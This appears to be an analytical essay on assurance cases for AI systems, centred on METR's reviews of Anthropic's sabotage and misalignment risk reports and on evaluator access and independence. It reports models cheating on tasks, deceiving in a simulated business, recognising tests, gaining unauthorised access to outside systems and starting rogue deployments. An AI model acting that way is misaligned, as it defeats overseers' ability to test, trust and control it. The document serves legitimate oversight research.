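Graydon and Holloway, two researchers at NASA, doubt that anyone should rely on numerical estimates of confidence in assurance arguments. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), they reviewed 12 techniques and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors had usually presented one example with a plausible answer. Hardly any had run a controlled experiment or compared their figures with the record of real systems.

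Graydon and Holloway then looked for examples in which the techniques gave implausible answers. Suppose a case has 20 sub-claims, 19 with 95% confidence and one with 5%. A simple average gives over 90% confidence in the whole case, even if the weak sub-claim is that the brakes work. With another technique, when they cut confidence that engineers had listed all the hazards from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. They concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

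Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these examples apply numbers to arguments that were already unsound. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer would reject a sub-claim with 5% confidence before anyone calculated an average. This answers the extreme examples well but is less helpful for a sub-claim at 70%, which one reviewer might accept as true and another might not. The reply is also an argument supported by examples, while Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments. Practitioners seem to share Graydon and Holloway's doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view.

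Bloomfield and Rushby use two cases to argue that numbers can sharpen people's judgement or suppress it. American officials understood a "fair chance" of success in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. But before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about rubber seals in cold weather.

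A more modest defence of putting numbers on confidence is that doing so improves the argument, whether or not the final figure is reliable. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on their case, but concluded that trying to do so can produce a better case. In the seven-day example, someone who has to put a figure on "no time is lost between the stages" must first notice that the case relies on that claim. In slides for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield describes the numbers as a way to explore assessments and trade-offs, and leaves the verdict to a written statement by the evaluators. Two parties could use the figures to find where they differ most and where more evidence would help.

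This defence is plausible, although Barrett and colleagues did not compare their case with one that another team had improved without numbers. It also gives the parties a reason not to publicise the overall figure prominently. A hospital that announces it is "94% confident" in its tool encourages patients to treat the figure as a measurement, when it may rest on several people's guesses and a disputed formula.

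### The cyber inability template after December 2026

Barrett and colleagues used a template for an inability argument, which is an argument that the model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable cyber risk, even without safeguards. Goemans and colleagues chose this approach because it is the simplest and best understood, and because developers largely relied on it in 2024. The main alternatives are to argue that safeguards keep a capable model under control, or that the model will behave well even though it could cause harm.

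They divide cyber risk into known kinds of attack and new ones. For known kinds, the developer describes a route to harm, such as a technically minded non-expert using the model to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It then chooses tasks that stand in for this, often hacking puzzles, and tests whether the model helps such a person perform like a trained beginner. The developer starts with the easiest ways to cause harm, since a model that fails at these is unlikely to manage harder ones. For new kinds of attack, which nobody can test for in advance, the developer relies on monitoring after release.

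Goemans and colleagues did not put a number on the top-level claim because they thought linking test scores to a numerical limit would suggest more rigour than the science could support. They also expected writing out the reasoning to reveal specific points of disagreement. One of the argument's central claims has since failed for the strongest models.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newest model succeeded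 in 12 out of 12 runs.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which was the right way to test an inability argument because such an argument has to hold without safeguards. The results therefore do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These are good reasons to be careful about using the results to predict attacks on real companies, but they do little to support the claim that the models could not even help a novice perform like a trained beginner.

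OpenAI no longer relies on a claim of inability either. It had already said it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", so even that model's failure on AISI's hardest network is weak evidence that it could not help a novice.

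A case for releasing the Astra models therefore needs a different argument, most likely that safeguards will stop people from misusing them, although none of this proves that release poses an unacceptable risk. The template's method of deriving specific tests from routes to harm could still be useful, with skilled testers trying to get round the safeguards. The parties would then have to judge how likely an attacker is to succeed where the testers failed. This is another forecast of human behaviour, and Barrett and colleagues thought 99.3% confidence was hard to reach for claims of that kind.

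## What happened when AI companies' risk arguments were reviewed

Since 2025 Anthropic has published several long arguments that its Claude models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed these arguments in detail, and Anthropic has revised some of them in response. Their exchanges are the fullest public record of a developer and an external reviewer negotiating over an assurance case for AI. METR has accepted Anthropic's overall rating of the risk every time but has often rejected the reasons Anthropic gave for that rating.

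Anthropic calls these documents risk reports, though Bowman describes the first as a safety case. They mainly cover sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users do not want.

### The pilot report of 2025

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk of sabotage contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They were writing about the models that Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They made three general claims about Opus 4:

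1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

For each of nine pathways to harm, they also listed the factors that make harm less likely and estimated how strong each factor is. The pathways include a model poisoning its successors' training data and a model distorting decisions inside a major government.

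METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) scored the claims in three ways. "Analytical rigour" is whether the reasoning supports the claim. "Adequacy of information" is whether Anthropic presented its evidence clearly and whether it could easily have added more. "Agreement" is whether METR believes the claim, given the report and anything else it knows. A reviewer can therefore accept a claim while criticising the argument for it, which a single pass-or-fail score would not allow.

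METR also graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim but doesn't overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue probably would. METR raised no critical issues about the pilot report. It agreed with the conclusion, the first general claim and the claims about all nine pathways, and it "mostly" agreed with the other two general claims.

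METR mainly doubted that concealment has to be complex. Training might teach a model to behave well whenever a situation resembles a test, much as a driver slows down near a speed camera without planning to. The model would then have no elaborate deception to hide, and Anthropic's tests would be weaker evidence that its goals are harmless. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were so limited, so the third claim depended partly on the first.

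The exchange began on 20 August 2025 and lasted about two months. METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions that its review would depend on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. Some concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training rewards or penalises that text, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent. Anthropic first replied that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure may not have been negligible, then revised parts of the report. A reviewer who saw only the finished text could easily have missed this issue.

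An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so it leaves out more than 11 of the original 23. Anthropic (2025) also edited the report in response to an internal team's review.

One of the three significant issues that remained was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions a model would need to take to sabotage safety research or poison training data. If the company took few precautions, even simple actions might be enough. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents.

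### Two arguments about Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic sent METR a new report, on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* reached the same conclusion as the pilot but arranged the argument differently. The pilot had begun with what the model could not do, whereas the new report began with the model's goals. It claimed that:

1. Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own.
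2. A broad assessment of Opus 4.6 found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. Limits on its planning and on how much it can reason without revealing it make ambitious harm very difficult, given Anthropic's safeguards.

The second claim is of little use without the third, because a clean result is weak evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the second claim but marked the third "uncertain". This was an undercutting defeater, because METR had no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous goals but had reasons to doubt that the assessment would have found any.

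One reason was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Another was that METR knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, cheated in 5, although METR had used different equipment and checks for the two models. Outside researchers had also seen Opus 4.6 deceive others while running a simulated vending business, but it sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game. None of this amounted to a dangerous goal, but METR argued that an assessment that had missed these faults might also have missed worse ones.

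METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR then reviewed the revision as well and published both reviews. METR (2026) recommends the first one to readers because it assesses the report as METR originally received it. METR later handled another Anthropic argument about Opus 4.6, on automated research, in the same way. Its lists of issues changed as follows:

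| Argument under review | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, 2026 | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor |
| Opus 4.6 and automated research, 2026 | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor |

These counts are useful for following a single exchange but not for comparing reports, because METR can record a broad objection as one issue or several.

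Most of the objections that Anthropic resolved in those six days could be answered with clearer reasoning or narrower claims. The first claim, for example, had relied on the idea that dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR replied that other stages could produce them too. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on that claim.

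Most of the significant remaining issues required new experiments. To defend its third claim, Anthropic would have to measure how often the model recognises a test and whether it then behaves differently. METR was still "uncertain" about that claim in its second review. Anthropic could resolve another issue by adding one sentence to the new report, restating the pilot report's assumption that no other major AI developer, whose safeguards might be weaker, uses a Claude model on a large scale.

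Private correspondence also changed some of METR's judgements. Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The company told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

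METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This was sensible evidence to use, but it isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

It also depends on how thorough the search for incidents is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The company found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August 2026, when it was assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a set that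 the search had missed.

The January incident happened in testing, so it does not contradict METR's remark about public use. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. But when METR wrote its first review of the Opus 4.6 report, neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have known about the incident, even though it involved that model.

### Sixteen answers to a survey

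Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) included a separate argument that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. A model that could do research without people might advance AI itself, or weapons, faster than anyone could respond.

Anthropic's models now scored so highly on most of its tests of independent work that the tests no longer showed the models' limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools. Three thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to discuss their answers, and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

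METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised both the survey and what Anthropic inferred from it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 employees had thought the chance was 49%. Employees could tell from the survey's title and wording that Anthropic was using it to decide whether the model had reached a danger level, which may have nudged them towards lower estimates. Anthropic had also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, though METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. METR's own experiments with software developers had already made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

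The sample was also small. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and none had dissented, up to 17% of all staff could still disagree, according to the formula used for the hospital's referral tool.

METR also objected to the step from the survey to the conclusion. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR replied that progress could speed up enormously if models ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction. It agreed with the sub-claim that the model could not fully automate research and with the conclusion that the risk was very low, but it marked the warrant connecting them "uncertain".

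METR learned of one factual mistake through its correspondence with Anthropic. One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR suggested reporting that one person had not directly answered and that the other 15 put the chance below 50%. It expected Anthropic to correct the report and dropped the issue from its updated review. The larger objections to the survey remained.

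METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field since its release. Someone who read only that METR "agreed" might wrongly assume that Anthropic's evidence had been sufficient.

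### From "very low" to "low"

In April 2026 Anthropic assessed a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and called the overall risk very low but higher than for its earlier models. It acknowledged errors that it considered safe for a model of this ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

In a report published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The report covered the period to 15 July and included Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2.

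Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, divides the argument about misalignment into eight main claims. In simplified form, they are:

| Subject | Claim |
|---|---|
| Abilities | 1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly |
| Goals and behaviour | 2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should cause little harm |
| | 3. Severe, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely |
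| | 4. Severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts should cause little harm |
| Safeguards | 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kinds in claims 2 and 4 |
| | 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from the kind in claim 3 |
| Gaps | 7. The analysis of threats is sufficient |
| | 8. The risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model is low |

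This structure makes the case easier to challenge than the earlier ones. For example, the phrase "somewhat likely" in claim 6 means that the safeguards might well fail against a thoroughly misaligned model, so the case depends heavily on claim 3, that such a model is very unlikely.

Anthropic supports claim 3 with four sub-claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained the current models, and its assessment of them. Each sub-claim alone supports only the conclusion that severe misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". To conclude that it is "very unlikely", Anthropic needs a warrant that the four reinforce each other. But if models can recognise when they are being tested, Anthropic could have misjudged both the earlier models and the current ones, so the first and last sub-claims could fail together.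 Anthropic lists the possibility that its models are more aware of being evaluated than it believes among the limitations of its argument.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

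This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It led to minor changes in METR's wording and no changes in its conclusions. In the earlier exchange over the chain of thought, a question from METR led Anthropic to correct its own evidence, but this review contains nothing similar.

A second review, on automated research, followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This kind of threshold is meant to prompt extra care before the danger becomes serious, so two parties can agree that the present risk is low and still disagree about what the company should do next.

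Alongside the review, METR published its own study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study reports that much of the evidence Anthropic kept out of the public version had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what to conclude from it. They were unsure even though they had much richer evidence by November than in May, when the parties had disagreed over whether a survey was good evidence.

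In its two reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic about misalignment and automated research, but it did not review the August report's section on chemical and biological weapons, which The Next Web considered the most serious part. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had left filters against helping people build biological weapons switched off for 11 months in contractors' conversations with its models.

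### The same rating for different reasons

The reasons the two parties gave for the ratings differed in most of these exchanges:

| Argument | What Anthropic mainly relied on | What helped persuade METR | What METR doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report | Weak abilities, poor concealment and no stable dangerous goals | Weak abilities and experience with earlier models | That tests would expose simple, habitual concealment |
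| Opus 4.6, sabotage | No sign of dangerous goals, and little ability to hide or act on them | Weeks of public use without a major incident | That the model could not hide such goals |
| Opus 4.6, research | A staff survey | METR's own tests, and no public reports of automated research | That the survey and the lack of full automation showed the risk was low |
| August 2026, misalignment | Eight claims about abilities, goals and safeguards | Limited abilities | That the report could confidently rule out misalignment |

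A conclusion can be more secure when two parties accept it for different reasons. If one trusts the safeguards and the other trusts the tests, the conclusion may still hold even if one of them is mistaken. METR's evaluations of Opus 4.6 strengthened the case in this way. But METR also questioned several of Anthropic's reasons, so the two agreed on fewer reasons for the conclusion than the length of the reports suggests.

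A hypothetical calculation shows what could happen when the next model arrives. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful goals, be able to act on them, and get past the safeguards. The company and the reviewer each estimate the probability of every step, assuming the previous ones have happened, and multiply their three estimates.

| Estimated chance | Company, current model | Reviewer, current model | Company, next model | Reviewer, next model |
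|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model has harmful goals | 1% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| It is able to cause a catastrophe | 10% | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |
| The safeguards fail | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| All three | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 40 |

The company and the reviewer agree exactly on the overall risk from the current model. The next model is much more capable, and they agree on how capable it is. But the reviewer's first estimate relied on the current model being weak, so its estimate for the next model is 50 times the company's. They had always disagreed about goals and safeguards, but this didn't affect the rating while the model could do little harm.

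*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving and getting harder to measure. An argument that a model is too weak to do harm can therefore fail because the model becomes strong enough or because reviewers can no longer show that it is still weak. Anthropic had already met the second problem in February, when it turned to a staff survey because most of its tests had become too easy.

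The parties could agree in advance on what would change their minds. In the pilot review, METR asked Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if the result were different. In 2026, METR asked for testable statements about which abilities a model needs for sabotage. If both had agreed, for instance, that a model can no longer be considered too weak for sabotage once it can complete a certain kind of task, they would have to settle their disagreement about safeguards when a model completed such a task.

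The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or disprove. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on published tests may mean only that training has taught models to do well on those tests. If Cotra is right, METR could have good reason to remain uncertain even if Anthropic answered every question promptly.

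### When the reviewer writes the assessment

In all these reviews, Anthropic chose the top-level claim and METR responded to it. METR reversed the roles in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by writing the assessment itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot study of the AI agents they used inside their own companies. The assessment concerned rogue deployments, in which agents operate without the company's knowledge or permission.

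According to URIBurner's summary of the report, *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), the main finding was that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them very robust. METR examined 44 documented incidents of misalignment. It also found that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

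In the same weeks, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low. The two findings are compatible because a small rogue deployment that people can shut down is not a catastrophe. But they give readers very different impressions, largely because they come from different questions. A developer that assesses only the risk of catastrophe can report that it is very low even when agents are already capable of earlier steps towards one.

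When the reviewer writes the assessment, the public can also compare companies on the same question, and the reviewer does not have to accept a developer's framing. METR, for example, objected that Anthropic's argument about research overlooked partial automation. If METR had written the argument, it could have made partial automation one of the first claims.

This approach also has drawbacks. A developer that writes its own case has to explain why it thinks its model is safe, and may find errors in doing so, as Anthropic did with the chain of thought. If METR writes the assessment, much of that work passes to people who know the systems less well. METR's framing, rather than the developer's, then needs checking. The Frontier Risk Report left out indirect ways AI systems could undermine human control, which a developer or another reviewer might consider the greater danger. One solution is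 for both the developer and METR to write, as they did in November 2026, when METR published its own study of Anthropic's research alongside its review of the company's argument.

### Safety cases during training

OpenAI has moved towards arguing for safety earlier in a model's development. In September 2026 it issued guidelines for safety cases in training. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before it moves from staff use to release.

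The timing of a review affects what the parties can negotiate. Anthropic's pilot report covered models that customers were already using. METR's objections could improve the text and the safeguards, but withdrawing a model would disrupt many people's work. If a reviewer finds a weak step in the argument before training continues, the developer can still change the plan relatively easily. The January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6 also shows that a model can cause harm outside the company before its release.

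A safety case has the least evidence while the model is still in training. METR relied on weeks of public use in its review of Opus 4.6, and on months of public use for automated research, but a model in training has no such record. Tests of an unfinished version may also become outdated as training continues. The developer would have to predict which abilities the model will gain, state in advance which results would make it stop training, and repeat the tests as the model changes. A reviewer could then check whether the company had kept to its own limits, even if the two still disagreed about why the model was safe.

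## Who can see the evidence, who can publish, and who decides

A reviewer can check whether a company has kept to its limits only if the company shares the relevant results. The reviewer must also be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion, and someone needs the power to stop the company if its argument fails. Without these conditions, a patients' group can comment on the case for the hospital's referral tool but has little to bargain with, because the company can withhold the test letters, insist on a confidentiality agreement, and switch the tool on whatever the group thinks.

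### What METR could see and publish

METR and Anthropic worked under a mutual nondisclosure agreement during the 2025 pilot review. METR read the sabotage report with and without the passages Anthropic kept from the public. It also read an internal team's draft review, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to place Opus 4 below one of its danger thresholds. METR published the list of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but Anthropic's answers stayed confidential.

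METR wanted to compare those answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. One interview is a weak check on a company of that size. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, in effect, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

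Anthropic also asked METR, which had seen the redacted passages, to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed and why, whether Anthropic had fairly weighed those reasons against the public's interest in transparency, and whether the redacted material affected any of METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, reasonable and accurately marked. It also recommended summarising some of the redacted material on differences between models, which Anthropic then did.

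This check covers only text that a company writes and then removes. Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research contained no specific redactions for METR to assess, because it summarised internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey without including them. METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate. A report can therefore have no redactions even when most of its evidence is private.

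The companies' control over METR's own text has varied from one piece of work to the next:

| METR's work | What METR had access to | What the companies could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot review, October 2025 | The full report, internal documents, written answers and one interview | Review it before publication |
| Four-company study, early 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information | Redact their own information or withdraw, but not veto the report |
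| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Veto it or redact any part |
| Study of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Much more internal information | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose this |
| Summary of tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | The model itself, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher | Edit METR's draft, subject to METR's approval |

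Anthropic did not change the pilot review. METR's informal understanding was that the company was checking for leaks, not approving conclusions about risk. Anthropic did not use its veto in October 2026 either, and Jurkovic and colleagues published a harsh assessment of the company's report.

Even so, a veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because readers don't know what a company has blocked. Suppose ten hospitals each commission a review of the referral tool, and four of the reviewers find serious faults. If the company vetoes two of those four, the public sees eight reviews, of which 25% are critical, when the true share is 40%. If the blocked reviewers can announce the veto, readers know that two reviews are missing and that as many as four of the ten may have been critical.

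The four-company study had a similar weakness. Until a company approved the release of its non-public information, it could withdraw without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it considered hard to defend and not very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

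### Employee-like access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead examine the information and share their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

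EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees equipment and a place to work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but according to EconoTimes, it can require them to redact certain sensitive ones.

The November study of Anthropic's research shows how much this last condition matters. METR could freely state its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing them. METR and Anthropic could argue about the reasons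 for the conclusions in private, but everyone else had to accept or reject them without seeing the redacted evidence.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a public report that left out uncertainty stated in the private version. Anthropic's public report in August described the speed-up from AI in its own research as significant but less than twofold. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording fits the central estimate, but a reader could easily think Anthropic had ruled out a speed-up of more than twofold.

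The wider access did not apply to everything METR published that autumn. METR's summary about Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026) was based on observations from September, before the announcement, and its text came from Anthropic's system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Readers therefore need to check the terms of each review, even when the same reviewer is assessing the same company.

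### Trade secrets and scarce expertise

Manufacturers face a similar conflict between secrecy and safety. Researchers in the German ExamAI project presented assurance cases for autonomous machinery at a workshop whose participants included experts from industry, accident insurers, workplace safety bodies and standards committees. A warehouse robot may use one company's camera on another company's vehicle and work in a third company's building, so all three have to contribute to the argument that it is safe. But the camera company may not want the others to know how its software works.

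A modular case can help because each company argues for its own component and tells the others what it guarantees and what it assumes. Adler and Klaes describe an infrared camera that detects workers. The supplier can guarantee detection only if a worker gives off enough heat for the camera to register, so the operating company may have to restrict what its workers wear. The operating company can understand this condition without seeing the software. Similarly, the referral tool's developer could guarantee a miss rate for typed letters from adult patients and keep its training data private. The hospital would then have to show that its letters are typed and come from adult patients.

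However, hiding the inside of a module also hides it from people who might find a mistake. Adler and Klaes point out that organisations differ in their ability to find counterarguments because they have different knowledge. A cardiologist at the hospital might have noticed that the developer's two consultants underrate chest pain in women, but under the guarantee she sees only the final miss rate. The developer could let a reviewer see the module in confidence, much as Anthropic did with METR, but the cardiologist would then have to trust that the reviewer knows enough about chest pain.

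Few reviewers know enough about both safety engineering and data science; according to the ExamAI discussion, people with a rich background in both are extremely rare. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's new arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face was in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

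Ideally, two auditors would reach the same verdict on the same assurance case. Guidance could help less experienced reviewers, but existing guides structure cases in different ways. Adler and Klaes found that the Zenzic framework for self-driving vehicles describes how to assess a case but not when to accept it. A checklist is easier to apply consistently than an assurance case, and can be quicker and cheaper because it needs less reasoning.

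The project recommended experimental spaces in which companies could try the approach, and support for organisations that cannot afford to help write standards. It also called for a change of culture in which safety engineers would move from checklists to arguments and AI researchers would adopt the rigour of safety engineering. Adler and Klaes do not report how many participants held each view, so the workshop is better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how many companies face them.

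### Is METR independent enough?

When few people have the necessary expertise, many of them have worked with one another or will later work for the companies they study. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by the research institute Carnegie Endowment on California's AI law, lists 13 authors. One has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California agency that receives reports under the law. Two more now work for Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research. These moves don't show that the report is biased.

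In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, citing as a precedent the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says an accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to withdraw. METR also has only about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands.

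METR accepts no cash from AI companies for its services but does accept free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers a valuable payment in kind. METR also received ten million dollars from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the parties always expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

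Finally, Gyges argues that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. This may be the most important objection in a negotiation, although Gyges calls it the least important, because even a reviewer with a thousand staff and no social or financial ties to Anthropic could not stop it from releasing a model.

METR's defenders can point out that it published a harsh review of Anthropic's August report, even though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. A reviewer that only wanted to please the company would be unlikely to write such a review. METR also publishes its conflicts of interest and the terms of its reviews. It has denied being an auditor, so some of Gyges's criticism applies more to Amodei's comparison than to METR. The October terms, which came after Gyges's essay, removed the veto.

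These are good reasons to believe that METR is honest, but they do not show that it is independent. METR has admitted to letting its relationships with companies affect some of its decisions, and readers cannot tell how much difference this made. It has also accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating every time. The rating may have been right each time, but readers cannot tell that from METR's agreement alone.

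Cotra, who worked on a METR investigation, gives the best reply. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can judge whether an investigation was competent and tough, and a company gains less from choosing a friendly evaluator. This reply doesn't depend on trusting METR, but it requires the company to let evaluators publish the evidence, and most of the evidence that METR found most informative in November remained secret.

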